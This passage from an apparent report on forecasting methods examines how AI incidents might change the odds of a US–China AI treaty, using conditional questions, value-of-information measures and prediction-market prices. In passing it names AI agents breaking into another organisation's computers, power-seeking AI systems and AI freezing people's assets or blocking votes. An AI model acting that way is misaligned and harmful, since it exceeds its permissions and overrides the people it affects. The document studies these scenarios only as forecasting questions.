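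The simplest version of the method compares the forecast given an incident with the unconditional forecast. This can understate the incident's effect, because the unconditional forecast already includes futures where an incident happens later. If an incident raises the chance of a treaty from 5% to 20%, and has a 40% chance of happening, the unconditional forecast is 11% and the comparison gives an effect of only 9 points. Comparing with a forecast for three years without any incident would give the full 15 points.

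Nobody can check a forecast about a world that did not happen. Karger and colleagues therefore divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In an experiment on questions with known answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and both did better than people who were not scored either way. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using it to judge ways to reduce catastrophic risks.

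Like a self-resolving market, the method rewards agreement, so if both groups assume that warning shots lead to treaties, members gain nothing by questioning it. The method can also discourage forecasters from using secret information. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster who knows it should use it. But if a diplomat knows about confidential talks that each of 50 people in the other group has a 0.1% chance of discovering, there is a 95% chance that none of them will, so the diplomat would score better by ignoring the talks.

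Comparing market prices just before and after a surprise avoids some of these difficulties, since the pace of progress and relations between governments hardly change within an hour, but traders' beliefs about them can. In the fast-progress example, an incident would raise the price of a treaty contract from 12.5 to 16.25 cents simply because traders would take it as a sign of fast progress.

### When the conditional forecast is the right one

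How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Researchers who prevent AI accidents might worry that they are also removing the pressure for a treaty. To find out whether they are right, they need to know how much an accident would change the chance of a treaty. If the fast-progress example described the real world, preventing every accident would not reduce the number of treaties.

A foreign ministry deciding how many negotiators to hire after an incident needs the chance of a treaty given that an incident has happened, which is 16.25% in the example. It doesn't need to know how much of that chance the incident caused. The causal figure of 12.5% would be less useful because it leaves out the fact that an incident is evidence of fast progress, and treaties are more common when progress is fast. A capability threshold may be an even better indicator because it is tied more closely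 to the pace of progress, which is also why its effect is so hard to isolate.

The warning-shot questions from McCaslin and colleagues are indicators in the same way. If a developer shut down a power-seeking AI system, that could be a good reason to think human extinction was more likely, even though the shutdown would not cause it.

An incident is informative only to the extent that it reveals something new. If the ministry in the example already knew that progress was fast, its forecast would be 20% before and after the incident.

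## What conditional questions show that unconditional ones do not

Most forecasts of an AI treaty are unconditional. Unconditional questions always resolve eventually, but when a forecast falls, readers usually can't tell whether forecasters have changed their minds about the danger or about governments, or whether there is less time left.

### Treaty forecasts since 2024

Metaculus has two unconditional questions about a treaty between the United States and China that "controls or monitors" AI development. One, opened in March 2024, requires both countries to be party to the treaty. The other, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*, requires only signatures.

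| Requirement | Date of forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Party to a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Signed a treaty | Autumn 2025 | 26% | 40% |

The fall from 20% to 16% looks like growing pessimism, but the passage of time could explain all of it. In October 2024 the two countries had about 5.2 years left before the 2030 deadline, and a year later they had 4.2. If a treaty is equally likely in every year, a forecast of 20% should drop to

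1 − 0.8^(4.2/5.2) ≈ 16.5%

The passage of time does not explain the changes in the other question. The forecast of a signature before 2035 fell from 59% to 40%, while the same calculation would have lowered it only to about 56%. The number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26 over those months, so the newcomers may have been more doubtful than the earlier ones.

Together, the two questions also imply a conditional forecast. Both countries have to sign a treaty before they can be party to it, so the chance that a treaty signed before 2030 is also in force by then is 16/26, or about 62%. That seems high for a treaty that might need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, and the ratio may be unreliable because different people answered the two questions. The chance of a treaty given an incident can't be calculated this way, because states can sign a treaty without an incident.

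Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe, gave a much lower number for a much nearer deadline. Its *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (2025) put the chance that the United States and China would agree on AI regulations by the end of 2026 at 1.3%, with individual estimates from 0.8% to 2%. The forecasters added that an agreement seemed extremely unlikely "barring a strong warning shot" on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and that new rules would take time even then. That comment is more informative about crises than the 1.3%. If the forecasters thought such a shock had a 1% chance of happening by the deadline, the 1.3% would be compatible with any probability of an agreement after it.

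One outcome that people can bet on in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* is an agreement before 2027, between at least the United States and China, that restricts research on the most advanced AI. Its price was 9% on March 7, 2026, 6% on March 10 and 8% in May. The whole market had only 11 traders in May, so a single small bet could account for either change. The rules, which an AI system wrote, require the agreement's text to cite the risk of extinction as its reason, so a cap that the two governments justified on military grounds would not count.

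Other Manifold questions cover different outcomes. In *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*, three traders had left the price at 34% for a US–China treaty by 2030 that relies on verification hardware in AI chips, but the treaty need not be binding. One option in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* requires a legally binding treaty, but at least three countries must sign it, so a treaty between only the United States and China would not count.

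Real-money traders have shown even less interest. Polymarket had a question on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China channel on AI safety by May 22, 2026, though that would be a dialogue, not a limit. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, recorded seven traders and $72 of trading. A related question on Kalshi is about companies rather than states. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed it at 10%, with about $5,000 traded in total and $4 in the previous day.

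### Value of information

Even after allowing for the passage of time, an unconditional forecast can fall either because an incident has become less likely, which is good news about AI safety, or because a treaty has become less likely to follow one, which is bad news about diplomacy. A forecaster who gives an incident a 40% chance, and a treaty a 20% chance after an incident and a 5% chance without one, puts the overall chance of a treaty at 11%. Lowering the chance of an incident to 30% reduces that forecast to 9.5%, and so does keeping the incident at 40% but lowering the chance of a treaty after it to about 16%.

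Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about a treaty from finding out whether an incident happens. In the appendix to their conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues define it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes from q to p, the divergence is

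D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(I) × D(P(T|I), P(T)) + P(not I) × D(P(T|not I), P(T))

In the example, the divergence is 0.0343 for a rise from 11% to 20% and 0.0226 for a fall from 11% to 5%. Their average, weighted by 40% and 60%, is about 0.027. The forecaster expects their log score on the treaty question to improve by the same amount, which is worth about 4 points on Metaculus's Baseline scale.

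A figure of 0.027 means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most that anyone could learn, which is the entropy of the outcome:

−0.11 × ln(0.11) − 0.89 × ln(0.89) ≈ 0.347

The result is 7.9%. Learning whether an incident happens would therefore resolve about 8% of the forecaster's uncertainty about a treaty.

A version based on variance is easier to calculate by hand. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an 11% chance is 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.0979, and the part that the incident resolves is

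P(I) × P(not I) × (conditional gap)² = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0054

That is 5.5% of the total. On either measure, more than 90% of the uncertainty remains, even though this forecaster thinks an incident would make a treaty four times as likely. In this forecaster's opinion, whether states sign a treaty depends mostly on factors other than the incident.

The measure distinguishes between the four opinions at the start of this report, even though all four put the chance of an incident at 40% and the overall chance of a treaty at 11%.

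| Opinion about the incident | P(T\|I) | P(T\|not I) | Uncertainty resolved (entropy version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a treaty more likely | 20% | 5% | 7.9% |
| It makes no difference | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| There is no treaty without it | 27.5% | 0% | 32% |
| It makes a treaty less likely | 5% | 15% | 3.9% |

The value is never negative, so it does not show whether an incident helps or hinders a treaty. It also falls when an incident is unlikely. The share of uncertainty resolved drops from 7.9% to 2.9% if the conditional forecasts stay at 20% and 5% but the chance of an incident is only 5%, because the forecaster expects to learn only that no incident happened. The value also counts anything that would change the forecast, whether or not the incident causes the treaty.

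McCaslin and colleagues have a second measure, the "value of discrimination", for disagreements between two people. It is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they expect to have once they know the answer to a question, such as whether an incident occurs. For example, two people might both put the chance of a treaty at 11% today, though one thinks an incident would make it more likely and the other thinks it would make no difference. An unconditional question would show no disagreement between them. After an incident, however, one would say 20% and the other 11%. Their expected disagreement is therefore larger than their present one, which makes the value of discrimination negative.

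### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues used these measures to find out which questions about AI are worth asking. They held 24 interviews of about an hour each between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

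For each of the 75 resulting questions, eight superforecasters estimated the chance that the event would happen, and the chance of extinction if it did and if it didn't. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, scoring each by the share of uncertainty about extinction that its answer would resolve. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. These were the top five in each group.

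| Questions from the interviews | Share | Popular platform questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes mass deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 3.55% | A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Power-seeking AI system | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
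| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning a difference at least this large would arise 2.5% of the time if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions that settle between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

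Both groups consisted of plain yes-or-no questions, and the researchers used conditional forecasts to rank them, so this result does not show that conditional questions outperform unconditional ones. The popular questions were also a weak comparison, since nobody had chosen them for what they would reveal about extinction.

The top question in the table probably scored high partly because it combines a disaster with the failure to respond to it. McCaslin and colleagues expect most questions to gain some value when a writer adds a condition that carries separate information. Of the 25 questions they classified under alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), two combine deaths or damage with a political response. So some interviewees thought of the incident and the reaction together, as people who talk about warning shots do.

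The study also shows that conditional forecasts can reveal disagreement about whether an incident raises or lowers the risk of extinction, which the unconditional forecasts would not have shown. On average, the specialists considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems froze people's assets or kept them from voting on a large scale than if they did not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since a warning shot might frighten governments and companies into taking more care. The institute replied that only four to six specialists had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to prompt a useful reaction. In another of the institute's studies, on escalating disasters with many deaths or great damage, a similar group of worried participants considered extinction less likely if the disasters happened. Either the kind of incident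 changes the answer or the groups were too small to trust.

The scores do not apply directly to treaties. A disaster could be strong evidence about whether AI will kill everyone but weak evidence about whether the US and Chinese governments will sign a treaty, or the reverse, so someone would have to collect the conditional forecasts again with a treaty as the final outcome. The sample was also small, with only eight people, who were relatively sceptical of the danger. Some of their forecasts were snap judgements made in a minute or less. The researchers averaged individual scores, so one person with unusual opinions could move a question far up the ranking.

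We also don't know whether forecasters would change their minds as much as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this from 2030, when the questions begin to resolve.

### The before-and-after test

The same check works for treaties. If the incident in the example happens and nothing else changes, the forecaster should raise their unconditional forecast from 11% to 20%, the probability they gave earlier for a treaty after an incident. If the deadline passes without the incident, they should lower it to 5%. A forecaster who stays at 11% after the incident, or jumps to 50%, either did not mean the earlier answers or has learned something that the question left out.

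An analyst can apply this test within days of an incident, whereas scoring the treaty forecast could take years. It also works whether or not states ever sign a treaty. But it only tests whether forecasters are consistent, so someone could move from 11% to exactly 20% and be wrong both times.

People may see the incident coming, which is one of several things that make the result harder to interpret. If reports of failing safeguards raise the chance of an incident from 40% to 80% beforehand, the forecast of a treaty should already have risen to 17%, and the incident itself adds only 3 points. An analyst should therefore compare the new forecast with the earlier conditional one and ignore the size of the jump.

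The incident may also be one of the milder ones that would meet the trigger. Suppose 90% of qualifying incidents are mild and give a treaty a 17% chance, while the other 10% are severe and give it a 47% chance. The conditional forecast is the weighted average, 20%. A forecaster who correctly lowers the forecast to 17% after a mild incident is being consistent. To distinguish this drop from a real change of mind, the analyst needs separate forecasts for mild and severe incidents.

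With a fixed deadline, the date of the incident matters too. In the earlier three-year example, a consistent forecaster with a conditional forecast of about 14% would raise it to 27% after an incident at the start of the period, but lower it to 10% after an incident two years in. The Metaculus forecasts show that time matters even when nothing happens.

Other news can also move the forecast in the same weeks. By July 2026, users of Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had listed two recent developments that pushed in opposite directions: a government request that OpenAI stagger the release of a new model, and a watered-down executive order. Measuring the change in the forecast over a short window around the incident excludes most such news, but it also excludes later news about the incident itself, which may matter more than the first reports.

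Many people who forecast before an incident never return to update their forecasts, and those who forecast after it may be different people. If a Metaculus median barely moves, forecasters may consider the incident unimportant, or most of them may not have visited the page since it happened.

### Prices around the July break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have been a good occasion for the test, which needed three forecasts. Two had to be made before July, one of the chance of a treaty and one of that chance if AI agents broke into another organisation's computers. The third was a new forecast of the chance of a treaty, made in August. Nobody seems to have published the conditional forecast. The existing forecasts are a poor substitute because Manifold's 8% for a restrictive agreement dates from May 2026 and Sentinel's 1.3% from September 2025.

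Sentinel's passing comment implies that forecasters who shared its view in 2025 should hardly have raised their estimates after an intrusion that killed nobody, since such an intrusion falls far short of the scale of September 11. That prediction makes the comment more useful than most of the published numbers, although it is too vague to score.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison concerns companies. In early June, Kalshi's price for a safety pause by any major AI company before 2027 was 10%. By October 10, Polymarket's price for a pause in training by Anthropic alone, within three weeks, was 40%, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. The two markets have different rules, but the size of the change suggests that traders had come to think a pause much more likely. The break-in may explain this, but so may the September call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, which bears more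 directly on what Anthropic would do.

A market price for a treaty from the same months would have been just as hard to interpret, because traders could have raised or lowered it in response to the summit in Washington without considering the break-in. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) considered AI a shared risk for the United States and China but expected competition between them to hinder cooperation.

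### When to ask which

The usual argument for unconditional questions is that they always settle and attract more forecasters. When the outcome is the same or similar, dropping the condition seems to about double the number of forecasters. In July 2026, Metaculus's unconditional *US-China AI Treaty?* had 22 forecasters, and the conditional pair with that question as its outcome had 11. The questions on American compute restrictions before 2050 had 106 without a condition and 52 with one. Metaculus's question on a US safety law or order had 820, but most of the gap between it and the treaty pair comes from the subject. Dropping the condition is useful, but a treaty question would still attract few forecasters.

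Even a question that settles may teach little. The first deadline in Metaculus's "party to" question passed at the start of 2025 without a treaty. Metaculus gave the community's forecast a Baseline score of 98.2 out of 100, which mostly shows that the answer was obvious.

The unconditional forecast, P(T), suits anyone who only needs to know whether limits are coming, such as a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will open in 2031. It already includes the chance of an incident, and the company would gain little from knowing which path leads to the treaty. A ministry planning its response to an incident needs the probability of a treaty after an incident, which could be far higher than P(T).

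A conditional forecast can also mislead without a baseline. In the same newsletter as its AI forecast, Sentinel gave a 1.2% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by the end of 2026 if someone shot down a Russian jet in NATO airspace by the end of March. Some of the forecasters thought the incident would raise the annual risk only from about 1% to 1.2%, so in their view most of the risk existed without it. Likewise, a 20% chance of a treaty after an AI incident shows the incident's effect only when compared with the chance of a treaty without it.

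People who want to test the theory of warning shots should pay more attention to the "if no" forecast, which assumes no incident. If an incident has a 5% chance, the site will annul the "if yes" forecast 95% of the time and score the "if no" forecast instead. Forecasters can therefore collect evidence on whether states sign treaties without a crisis, but evidence on what a crisis would do stays scarce. When an incident is this unlikely, the unconditional question serves almost as well. If the forecasts were 20% with an incident and 5% without one, the unconditional forecast would be 5.75%, less than a percentage point above the "if no" forecast.

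Asking all the questions at once allows a further check. The law of total probability, rearranged, gives the chance of an incident that a set of treaty forecasts implies:

P(I) = (P(T) − P(T|not I)) / (P(T|I) − P(T|not I))

If the forecast chance of a binding treaty is 11% overall, 20% with a major AI incident and 5% without one, the implied chance of an incident is 6/15, or 40%. If a separate question puts the chance of an incident at 10%, the forecasts are inconsistent, because the overall chance of a treaty should then be 6.5%. This check is less precise than it looks, since raising the overall forecast by one point, to 12%, raises the implied chance of an incident to 47%. It becomes useless as the difference between the forecasts with and without an incident approaches zero.

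A mismatch does not show which number is wrong. On a site like Metaculus, the conditional forecasts are worth checking first because fewer people make and update them. On a panel, the organiser can show members their own numbers and ask which one they want to change. The answer may be the most informative part of the exercise, since a member who lowers the chance of a treaty after an incident has a different view of governments from one who raises the chance of the incident.
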